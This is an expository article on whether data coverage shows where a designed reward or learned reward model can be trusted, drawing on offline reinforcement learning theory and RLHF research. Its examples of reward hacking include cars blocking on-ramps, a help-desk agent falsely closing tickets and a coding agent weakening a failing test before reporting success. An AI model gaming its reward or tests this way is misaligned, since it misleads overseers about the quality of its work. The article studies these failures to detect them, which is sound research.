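# Whether data support shows where a designed reward can be trusted

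## What a designed reward is and what data support means

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, called the agent, to collect a high total score over time. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. A designed reward is a reward function written by a person. The intended reward, which some papers call the true reward, is the rule that would express what the designer wants. Usually nobody has written it down, and the designed reward often differs from it. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well by the rule it optimises but badly by the intended reward. A standard example is a vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust, so it spits dust out to collect it again.

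Designers cannot foresee every situation, so it would help to know where a designed reward can be trusted. One proposal borrows from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Offline algorithms rely on their estimates where the record has plenty of data and lower them where it has little. Applied to rewards, this would mean trusting the designed reward where there are data and distrusting it elsewhere. Whether that is good advice depends on which data are meant and what the reward is being trusted for.

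### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects Rob to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, and she wants it to arrive quickly and avoid the grass where it can. In the paper's simulation, her reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. This works well on the training map, which is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but Rob is then used in a world that also contains lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and Rob may drive straight into it.

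In the standard formalism, a state is a situation the agent can be in, which in this story is Rob's square on the map. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here a move in one of four directions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

The score lava gets depends on how Alice built the reward. In the researchers' simplest version, Rob has a working lava sensor, and the weight on that sensor could be anything, because every weight produces the same behaviour on a map without lava. In a harder version, a classifier sorts each square into dirt, grass or target. It has to put lava in one of those classes, and sometimes it labels lava "target". In another version, the reward is a linear regression on 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains, and its output on lava is an arbitrary extrapolation.

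That regression is a reward model, meaning a model fitted to judgements or labels. Unlike a hand-written rule, it can be wrong because its sample was small or noisy. The literature often calls both proxy rewards, meaning rewards that an agent optimises in place of the intended one. The distinction matters here because evidence about fitted rewards applies only partly to written ones.

### Support, coverage and occupancy

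Suppose Rob has a log of 1,000 steps produced by an older, cautious policy. This is the base policy, or reference behaviour. Alice is considering a new policy that takes a shortcut across lava and so reaches the target more often. The numbers in this table are invented. For simplicity, they count steps by terrain and leave out the direction Rob was moving.

| Terrain | Visits in the log (n) | Share of the log | Share under the new policy | Density ratio | 1/√n |
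|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 800 | 0.800 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.035 |
| Grass | 175 | 0.175 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.076 |
| Target | 25 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Lava | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | infinite | undefined |

The two columns of shares are occupancies, which measure how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action. The usual definition discounts later visits. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the occupancy of state s and action a is (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by occupancy, so reward errors in combinations the policy never reaches don't change that average.

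The density ratio is the new policy's occupancy divided by that of the data. Support is the set of states and actions that have more than zero probability under the data distribution, so each is either in support or not. Coverage is the degree to which the data represent the situations a particular policy will reach. The target is in support here, but for the new policy, the log covers it less well than it covers dirt.

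A log is a sample, so an empty row does not prove that something lies outside support. If a kind of square has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at each step, there is about a 37% chance that it will be missing from a log of this length.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage by the largest density ratio between a policy and the data, which they write as C* for the best policy. C* equals 1 when the log comes from an optimal expert, and it grows as the log departs from what the best policy would do. For Rob's new policy, the ratio is infinite with the lava row and would be 4 without it. Steier (2026), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the target policy's ratio is infinite, an offline learner cannot reliably improve without further assumptions.

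### Why offline learning is pessimistic

Picking the option with the best average reward in the log can fail badly when some options were rarely tried. Rashidinejad and colleagues give a simple case with one decision. The best option always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1/4. Suppose the log contains 990 tries of the best option and one try each of ten others. There is about a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 on its only try, so that its average in the log is 1. The learner then picks that option and loses half the expected reward it could have had.

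More data of the same kind does not always help. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two options where the log contains only one try of the worse option. They prove that the expected loss stays above 0.075 however long the log grows.

In problems with many steps, the error also spreads. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this "best action" may be one that does not appear in the log, chosen because its value is overestimated, and that the overestimate then feeds into the values of all the steps leading up to it. An agent that can act would try the overrated action and discover the error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, points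 out that an offline learner never gets this correction, so the errors build up over training.

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each option by a low estimate of its value. The learner takes the option's average reward in the logged data and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of visits n grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues use √(log(2A/δ) / 2n), where A is the number of options and δ the accepted chance of error. With eleven options and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1.74/√n. The lucky option, with its one visit, drops from 1 to −0.74. The option with 990 visits drops only from 0.50 to 0.44, so the learner chooses it. An option with no visits gets an estimate of zero and a penalty of 1, the whole width of the reward scale.

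The 1/√n comes from sampling error, since the average of n independent draws typically misses the true mean by about that order. Chen and colleagues show that, with this kind of penalty, the chosen option falls short of the best one by at most 4√(C* log(4A/δ) / N) with high probability, where N is the total number of samples and is not too small. The bound halves with four times the data and doubles when the density ratio C* is four times as large. Rashidinejad and colleagues add that the learner does nearly as well as any option the data cover, whether or not that option is the best one, which is about the most one can expect from a fixed log.

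### What changes when the doubt is about the reward

All of this assumes that the rewards are correct. In the one-decision examples, the recorded payoffs are noisy but correct on average. For problems with many steps, Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the exact reward function, so the penalty covers only uncertainty about where actions lead. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) state in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the theory guarantees performance only when the reward in the data is the true one.

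A designed reward is in nearly the opposite position, because nobody has to estimate it. Alice can compute her score for any square on any map, whether or not Rob has ever been there. But she cannot compute the gap between that score and her intention, and more visits do not reduce it. If she wrote −0.2 for grass but on reflection would have wanted −2, because the grass is a neighbour's flower bed, her rule is off by 1.8 after 175 logged visits to grass. It is still off by 1.8 after 175 million visits, when a penalty of 1/√n has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth.

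Part of the statistical argument still holds for a reward model. More samples of grass improve the regression's score for grass, provided the labels are right, but they give no information about lava. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from demonstrations, describes both problems. The demonstrations only partly cover the person's intent, so the model may learn a stand-in for it, and the robot then encounters objects and layouts unlike those in training.

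So a count-based penalty on a written rule needs some justification other than sampling error. The obvious one is that the designer has probably seen or pictured the agent in common situations, and would have changed the rule if the result had looked wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue along these lines in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and write a reward that captures their objective under it. That is plausible, but it is a claim about people, and the theorems of offline learning don't support it. Laidlaw and colleagues call the two settings fundamentally different, because offline learning suffers from missing coverage while their own problem is a wrong reward.

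### Support of which data?

If the argument depends on the designer, the log may not be the right dataset. At least three datasets are relevant, and one may cover a situation that another does not.

Offline theory is about the agent's own training data, which show where actions lead. Suppose that an earlier, reckless robot left hundreds of steps on lava in Rob's log, and that Alice never looked at them. Lava is then well inside the log's support, but her rule is as wrong about it as before. Alice may instead have thought about lava, scored it −5 and kept the robot away from it. Her score for lava is then fine, even though the log contains none.

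The designer checked the reward on a separate and usually much smaller set of cases. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers who had published driving systems how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear rule and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them. The checked cases were therefore whatever the policies did during tuning. Those policies were trained on earlier drafts of the rule and may behave quite unlike the policy that produced a given log. In an experiment in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose between reward functions to suit an expert whose preferences they knew from a ranking of 12 trajectories.

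Language models now write many such rules, which can further reduce the number of cases a person looks at. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward. In one run on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. The program kept the best reward and passed it back for revision. Such a reward still counts as a written rule, since nobody fitted it to judgements. But the designer's check in this loop is a success rate, and a person may have watched few or none of the trajectories behind it.

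The remaining set is the data used to fit a reward model, which a purely written rule doesn't have. These data need not resemble anything the agent does. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models propose a handful of measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition during a pandemic. Their method then draws imagined trajectories at random from the guessed range of each feature, collects preferences between pairs of them, and fits weights to those preferences. It takes no steps in the environment, and many of the imagined trajectories may be physically impossible. Checking whether the agent's log covers a situation would therefore be very little help in judging where those weights are reliable.

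In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of tuning chatbots, the sets are closer together. A starting model produces the answers that people compare, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and training then begins from that same starting model. The agent's behaviour and the reward model's data therefore have much the same support at first, but they separate as training changes the agent. This initial overlap is probably one reason people speak of "the data" as if there were only one set. A hand-written reward doesn't come with this overlap, so a claim of support has to name its dataset.

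### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

The strictest meaning is that the designed reward is within some constant c of the right score for every state and action. Average reward is a weighted average of these scores, so no policy's average can be off by more than c, and the policy that looks best by the designed reward can trail the truly best one by at most 2c. Real rewards rarely meet this standard. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the gap between the designed reward and the right score becomes arbitrarily large in certain states, and lava is one such state.

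A weaker requirement is that the reward ranks policies correctly. Doubling every score makes almost all of them wrong but doesn't change the ranking. In practice, researchers compare trajectories instead of policies, because people can look at trajectories. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward human-aligned if it respects a given preference ordering over trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test their learned reward by ranking 500 trajectories under it and under the true reward, then computing the rank correlation.

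A designed reward that ranks trajectories correctly can still rank policies wrongly when outcomes involve chance. Suppose three trajectories have intended scores of 0, 1 and 10 and designed scores of 0, 9 and 10, so both rewards rank them in the same order. A policy that always produces the middle trajectory scores 1 by the intended reward, and a policy that picks the worst or the best by coin toss averages 5. By the designed reward, the first policy scores 9 and the second still averages 5, so the ranking is reversed. Requiring a correct ranking of all policies is nearly as demanding as requiring the intended reward itself. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy counts as "unhackable" only if it equals the true reward up to scaling.

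In the most modest sense, a designed reward can be trusted if optimising it produces a policy that does at least as well, by the intended reward, as the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use this threshold in their definition of reward hacking. In one of their test cases, a few autonomous cars help to regulate highway traffic. The intended reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, a sensible choice under ordinary human driving. An agent that optimises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move freely while the rest wait indefinitely. By the intended reward, where higher is better, the human-like base policy scores about −2,300 and the optimised policy about −57,000.

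Rob's table shows how this standard differs from the other two. If Alice's rule gives lava a score of 0, the old policy averages 0.07 per step and the shortcut averages 0.14, so Rob takes the shortcut. Whether that counts as hacking depends on lava's intended score. If that score is −1, her rule is off by 1, but the shortcut still beats the old policy. The shortcut is worse than the old policy only if lava's intended score is below −1.2. If no route worth taking crossed the lava, even an enormous error would do no harm.

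Data support is most directly relevant to this last standard, because the base policy is both the source of the data and the baseline to beat. It is much less useful to someone who needs the score itself to be correct.

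## Deciding whether a language model's output or an agent's action is covered

Rob's map had four kinds of square, so Alice could count his visits to each. A language model has far too many states for this. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual formalism, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Even with only two sensible choices for each token, a 100-token answer could be written in about 10³⁰ ways. A dataset of a million answers would contain practically none of the answers the model writes next, so if support means appearing in the data, almost every new answer is outside it.

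If support means any nonzero probability under the model, it includes every text that the generation rules permit, even random strings. A language model computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). An exponential is never zero, so every permitted text gets some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. A usable test therefore needs a threshold or a distance that somebody chooses.

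The number of attempts allowed can decide the result. Wu and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a question as within a model's reach if at least one of n attempts was correct. On a leg-counting task with one attempt per question, the trained model solved 28% of the questions and the original model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the original 40%. Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 0.3%. These figures measure what a model can solve, not where a reward is reliable, but a support test for rewards has the same kind of free parameter.

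*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold on the density ratio. Applied to a new policy π and a base model π₀, its coverage profile is the probability that an answer y drawn from π for a prompt x satisfies π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ≥ N, meaning that y is at least N times rarer under the base model. The KL divergence, a more common measure, is the average logarithm of the same ratio. In an experiment on graph problems, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the text, while the coverage profile did not depend on length. A large KL divergence on long answers therefore does not prove that coverage is poor.

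Chen, Huang and colleagues add that neither quantity can be estimated in general, because the ratio requires the probability that the data's source assigned to each text. That probability can be obtained when another language model wrote the text and its probabilities are accessible, but not when people wrote it.

### What overlap requires in many dimensions

Statisticians face the same problem when they compare treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics. The comparison needs both kinds of patient to exist, a condition they call overlap. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies a strict version, in which the probability of treatment stays between η and 1 − η whatever the patient's characteristics. This is equivalent to limiting the density ratio between the two groups. For groups of equal size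 and η = 0.1, the ratio must stay between 1/9 and 9.

They prove that strict overlap forces the groups to become more alike as the number of characteristics p grows. The average difference between the groups' means shrinks towards zero, unless the characteristics are so correlated that a few underlying factors account for nearly all the variation. For uncorrelated characteristics with a standard deviation of 1 and η = 0.1, the average difference is at most 2.67/√p, which is 0.27 for a hundred characteristics and 0.027 for ten thousand. This limit applies to the populations themselves, so collecting data on more patients does not change it.

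Another of their results applies more directly to text. Under strict overlap, the KL divergence between the groups stays below a fixed limit however many characteristics there are. This divergence is the sum of each characteristic's contribution given the earlier ones, so the average contribution must fall towards zero as more are added. If the characteristics are tokens, the sum is the usual token-by-token divergence between two language models.

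The KL divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest density ratio. If a developer allows a ratio of up to one million on whole answers, the new model's KL divergence from the old model is at most 13.8 nats, which averages 0.014 per token over 1,000 tokens. A strict cap on whole-text ratios therefore allows very little change in how the model writes.

D'Amour and colleagues show that if treatment depends on the characteristics only through a summary of them, overlap in that summary is enough. For a reward, this would mean checking coverage of only the few features that the intended reward depends on, which requires knowing what they are.

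### Convex hulls and distances

Another approach uses a neural network to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats that list as a point. A new point counts as covered if it lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that this test fails as dimensions are added. For points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the data's convex hull goes to zero as d grows if the dataset has fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points. At d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data, so data on a one-dimensional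 curve still need exponentially many points if the curve bends through many dimensions.

Learned embeddings don't solve the problem. The researchers took 512-number embeddings from an image network, randomly kept 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
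| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These test images come from the same collections as the training images, and neural networks classify such images very well. A hull test using all 512 dimensions would reject practically everything, including the cases the network handles correctly.

Two-dimensional plots of embeddings mislead in the other direction, so someone who judges coverage from them by eye will tend to overestimate it. Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners of a high-dimensional cube with eight popular methods. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, but many seem surrounded in the plots.

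Engineers meet a similar problem when they use a fitted model inside an optimisation program, because the optimiser tends to choose inputs where the model's predictions are too optimistic. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, survey ways to keep the optimiser near the data. One is to enlarge the hull by a chosen radius. A one-class support vector machine computes a weighted sum of similarity scores, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), over selected data points xᵢ and accepts x if the sum is high enough. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data and rejects points that end up alone after only a few splits. The user has to supply the radius, γ or the minimum number of splits, which the data alone do not determine.

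Zhu and Burer's method adds the model's output as an extra coordinate before taking the hull, so it can reject an ordinary-looking input whose predicted value is inconsistent with the values observed for similar inputs. On test problems with known answers, it generally gave smaller prediction errors at the chosen optimum than existing methods. It might suit reward models, since an optimiser searches for unusually high scores.

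All distance-based tests work only if distance in the embedding reflects what matters to the reward. The commands "rm -r ./build" and "rm -r /build" differ by one character, and an embedding may well place them close together. But the first deletes a folder in the current directory, and the second deletes one at the top level of the file system. A harmless change of language or layout could move a text much further in the embedding.

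### A likelihood threshold in practice: BSPO

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of support to individual tokens. It estimates β(a|s), the probability that token a follows text s in the answers used to train a reward model. A token is supported if β(a|s) > 0, and an answer is supported if all its tokens are.

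Estimating β adds little computation. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers and train them together, so the same network scores an answer and estimates how well the data support it.

Their training method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), changes the Bellman operator, the rule that updates the estimated value Q of each action. The standard rule sets Q(s, a) to r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], which is like Q-learning but uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one. BSPO keeps this rule for supported tokens. For unsupported tokens, it sets Q to r_min/(1 − γ), the lowest possible discounted total, where r_min is the lowest possible reward. Training therefore steers the policy away from unsupported tokens.

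Dai and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens, and that supported tokens keep their ordinary values under such a policy. As long as a policy still sometimes picks unsupported tokens, the supported tokens that lead to them lose value too. The count-based penalty of offline learning, by contrast, lowers every estimate to some extent.

The proofs need β to be exactly zero for some tokens, but a softmax never outputs zero. In practice, according to the appendix, the researchers count a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is 10⁻⁴ or less. They also tried other thresholds between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Training worked well across a hundredfold range, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, but improved more slowly at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷, so the threshold needs tuning. They suggest that 10⁻³ excludes some legitimate tokens and 10⁻⁷ lets some bad ones through.

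Human judgements are expensive, so the main experiment used a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of the intended reward. The researchers trained it on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 data points. They trained three smaller proxy reward models on the relabelled data, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored it.

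With most of the methods they compared, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, and the number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply at the same time. With BSPO, both scores rose and unsupported tokens stayed rare. In a separate test, GPT-4o judged the answers instead of humans. Standard training beat the starting model in 51% of comparisons after 79 steps but only 47% after 158, while BSPO rose from 58% to 62%.

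Dai and colleagues also checked whether support predicts accuracy. They collected answers from standard training runs, paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and recorded whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same answer. The proxy and the gold model agreed on 75.91% of supported comparisons and 58.10% of unsupported ones, where chance would give 50%. Two further runs gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%, so the gap ranged from about 9 to 18 percentage points. Support therefore helps identify where this kind of reward is reliable.

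But the proxy was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons, which is close to its error rate on ordinary test data. Passing the support test therefore restores only the proxy's normal reliability, and an optimiser that searches for high scores can still find mistakes among supported comparisons. The proxy was also right more often than not on unsupported comparisons, so ignoring them all loses some information. If half the comparisons were supported, trusting only those would raise accuracy from 67% to 76% but leave the other half undecided.

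The gap may also overstate the effect of support, because the comparison doesn't separate it from the effects of training time and answer length. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, when the policy had had time to find the proxy's weaknesses. Under standard training, answers also grew towards the 512-token limit. A longer answer has more chances to include an unsupported token, and reward models may also overrate it.

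Likelihood also depends on style. Wu and colleagues measured a small model's perplexity on reasoning written by two stronger models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower values mean more predictable text. The problems came from a 2024 mathematics competition, and neither the small model nor its further-trained version could solve them. The perplexity was 1.82 for text by DeepSeek-R1 and 8.76 for text by Claude Sonnet 4. The small model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which probably explains much of the difference. A likelihood threshold could therefore reject a good answer because its style is unfamiliar, or accept a bad one because its style is familiar.

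For a written rule, one could estimate β from the cases the designer checked, but the accuracy figures would not apply, because they show how a fitted model becomes less accurate away from its data.

### The effect of length

Requiring every token to pass makes the result depend heavily on length. Suppose each token independently has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold. A 1,000-token answer is then fully supported with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 10,000-token answer, the probability is about 0.005%.

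| Answer length in tokens | Fully supported if 0.1% of tokens fail | Fully supported if 0.01% of tokens fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 512 | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

Treating tokens as independent is a simplification, because unusual tokens tend to cluster, for example when an answer quotes an unfamiliar name or a line of code. If they came in separate runs of ten, the 0.1% failure rate would leave about 90% of 1,000-token answers and 37% of 10,000-token answers fully supported. These shares fall more slowly with length than they would if tokens were independent, but a long enough answer still almost always fails.

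BSPO avoids part of the problem during training because it lowers the value of individual unsupported tokens instead of rejecting the whole answer. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished answer's score still has to deal with it. They could allow a fixed share of unsupported tokens, but a share of 0.1% permits ten in a 10,000-token answer, and one wrong digit in a drug dose may make the answer harmful.

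A token-level threshold can also be too lenient. A token with probability 0.001 easily passes BSPO's threshold, but a thousand such tokens in a row have a joint probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. An answer can therefore pass at every token even though the data source would practically never produce anything like it.

### Discriminators and ensembles

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell situations reached by the new policy from those reached by the base policy. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's logit is the logarithm of the density ratio, so there is no need to estimate either policy's occupancy separately. ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' method for keeping a policy's occupancy close to that of the base policy, uses a discriminator to estimate this ratio.

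*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the original implementation updated the discriminator too few times per round of policy training to estimate the ratios accurately. Where the base policy never goes, the true ratio is infinite, so the logit would have to grow without limit. An under-trained discriminator is dangerous because it can make such uncovered situations look covered. The trained policies still entered regions that the base policy rarely or never visited. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator much longer and left the rest of the method unchanged, the policies spent significantly less time in unvisited regions.

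Longer training may not be enough. In simulations of pandemic control and glucose monitoring, Liu and colleagues detected no unvisited situations under any policy, but they warn that the discriminator may still have been under-trained or unable to pick up rare events. Their count can't rule out either problem because it depends on the same discriminator, with a situation classed as unvisited when the discriminator's output was infinite.

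They also prove an upper bound on the discriminator's error. The bound shrinks with the number of samples n as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. It applies to the average error over situations the base policy visits, so it gives no assurance about situations the policy never reaches.

A discriminator is more useful for disproving coverage than for establishing it. D'Amour and colleagues show that under strict overlap, no discriminator's accuracy can exceed 1 − η, so an accuracy of 99% rules out strict overlap with η = 0.1. An accuracy of only 60% is inconclusive, because overlap may be good or the discriminator may be weak. On long texts, small differences in each token add up, so a strong discriminator will often separate two models that differ in unimportant ways.

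Another approach is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data don't support an answer. Dai and colleagues tested ensembles of four models that differed only in their random seed. One variant used the lowest of the four scores, and another subtracted a multiple of their variance from the average. They report that neither dealt reliably with unsupported answers, because all four models can overrate the same answer. With GPT-4o as judge, however, the lowest-score variant stayed steady, beating the starting model 53% of the time after 79 steps and 52% after 158. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy.

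Models trained on the same data have the same gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence that the data covers a case. With a single written rule, there is nothing to compare. Several engineers could each write a rule and compare them, but if none of them thought of lava, they would probably all leave its reward at zero.

### Agents and whole histories

Coverage is also hard to judge for an agent that runs commands, edits files or sends messages, because whether an action is acceptable often depends on what came before it. Suppose an engineer rewards a coding agent for the share of tests that its program passes. Her log has many runs in which the agent edited test files, since writing tests is ordinary work, and many in which it ran the tests and finished, so each kind of step is well covered. But the log may have no run in which the agent weakened a failing test and then finished, and the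 reward for such a run would be badly wrong. If the state includes the whole history, this run is outside the data, but so is almost every other new run. Checking each step separately avoids that problem but misses the combination of steps.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a trained agent with its base model on both single steps and whole runs. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning and evaluated it on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Holding the history fixed, they measured how unlikely each action was under the base model by computing its negative log-likelihood. The mean was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. For the trained agent's complete successful runs, the log-likelihood was about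 228 higher under the trained agent than under the base model. For the base model's successful runs, the difference was 26.

A difference of 228 means the trained agent is about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the base model to produce such a run. A lenient test of single actions could pass most of these runs even though the base model would practically never produce them. The figure for whole runs, unlike the figure for actions, includes the agent's written reasoning, so some of the 228 may reflect a change in how the agent reasons rather than in what it does.

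The difference arises because small changes multiply. If each step is 5% more likely under the new policy, a run of 100 such steps is about 130 times as likely. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this pattern when language models are trained with reinforcement learning on long outputs. The density ratio for the next token stays fairly stable along the text, but the ratio for the state, which is all the text so far, drifts steadily further from 1. Limiting the change at each token therefore doesn't limit how far the model moves into unfamiliar states.

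Whether coverage of single steps is enough depends on how the reward combines the steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares the largest density ratio for single state-action pairs with the largest ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Coverage of single steps can still be enough when the learner sees only one outcome per trajectory.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that the number of trajectories needed depends on how the goal combines the steps. If the goal is a sum of step rewards, the number grows roughly as H⁴C/ε², where H is the number of steps, C is the largest density ratio for a single step, and ε is the acceptable loss. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good coverage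 of each step.

For example, suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options, one of which is right, and the base policy chooses at random. Each option appears in about half the log at every step, so the density ratio for the perfect policy is only 2 at each step. If the outcome is the number of right choices, a learner can work out which options raise the total. But if the outcome is 1 for a perfect run and 0 otherwise, only about one run in a million scores 1, so the outcomes in a log of ordinary size are all 0.

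These theorems apply directly to reward models because they are about learning a reward from outcomes. The engineer whose test-passing rule is already written has nothing to estimate, but the same arithmetic applies when she checks the rule. If what she wants is a sum of separate qualities of each step, she can check one kind of step at a time. If it depends on how steps combine, as when an agent edits a test and then reports success, she has to check the combinations, and her log will contain only a tiny fraction of them.

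## Checking the reward inside the covered region

A coverage test can show that the data contain cases like the new one, but not that the reward scores those cases correctly. Dai and colleagues' reward model, for example, was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons. A reward can fail even on cases that appear many times in the log, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes proxy rewards as breaking down in out-of-distribution regions, meaning on cases unlike the training data.

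### A loophole that the log contains

Suppose a company has a log of 100,000 tickets handled by a help-desk assistant. In 49.5% of the tickets, the assistant answered the customer's question, and the intended and designed rewards are both +1. In another 49.5%, it sent a useless reply, and both rewards are −1. In the remaining 1%, it wrongly closed the ticket as a duplicate of an earlier one. The designed reward for these tickets is +2, because the company wants duplicates closed to save staff time. The intended reward is −1, because the customers never got an answer.

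All three kinds of ticket are in support, and the rarest has 1,000 examples. The designed and intended rewards have a covariance of 0.970 and standard deviations of 1.000 and 1.015, so their correlation across the log is about 0.96. But an agent that maximises the designed reward will close every ticket as a duplicate, which gives an average intended reward of −1, the worst possible, compared with −0.01 in the log.

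| Policy | Average designed reward | Average intended reward | Largest density ratio | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the log | 0.02 | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answer the question | 1 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| Always close as a duplicate | 2 | −1 | 100 | 99 |

The correlation is high because it is an average over the log, where the loophole makes up only 1% of cases. The count-based penalty used in offline learning is also too small to offset the loophole's higher score. With 1,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.03, while the loophole scores one point more than an honest answer.

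The density ratio is much more informative than support here. The χ² divergence in the last column is the average of the squared density ratio over the log, minus one. For the loophole policy, the ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, so the divergence is 0.01 × 100² − 1 = 99. For a policy that always answers the question, the divergence is about 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well a new policy does by the intended reward, and that bound depends on this divergence, not on support.

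A high ratio doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. If closing these tickets really were worth +2, the ratio would still be 100, and limiting it would keep the company from its best option. The ratio also becomes less informative as the loophole becomes more common. If 20% of the tickets were false duplicates and the other two kinds made up 40% each, the divergence for the loophole policy would be only 4. The correlation would then be the better sign, since it would drop to 0.41. But the company can compute a correlation only if someone has scored a sample of tickets by the intended reward.

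### Kinds of error in covered cases

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents on these rewards, measured how the agents scored on the intended reward, and sorted the flaws by type.

A rule has the wrong weights if it includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a traffic reward might count commute time properly but set too small a penalty for acceleration, which causes emissions. A rule uses the wrong measure if it replaces what the designer cares about with something related, such as average speed in place of commute time. A rule is too narrow in scope if it measures the right thing only in some places or at some times. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on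 its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

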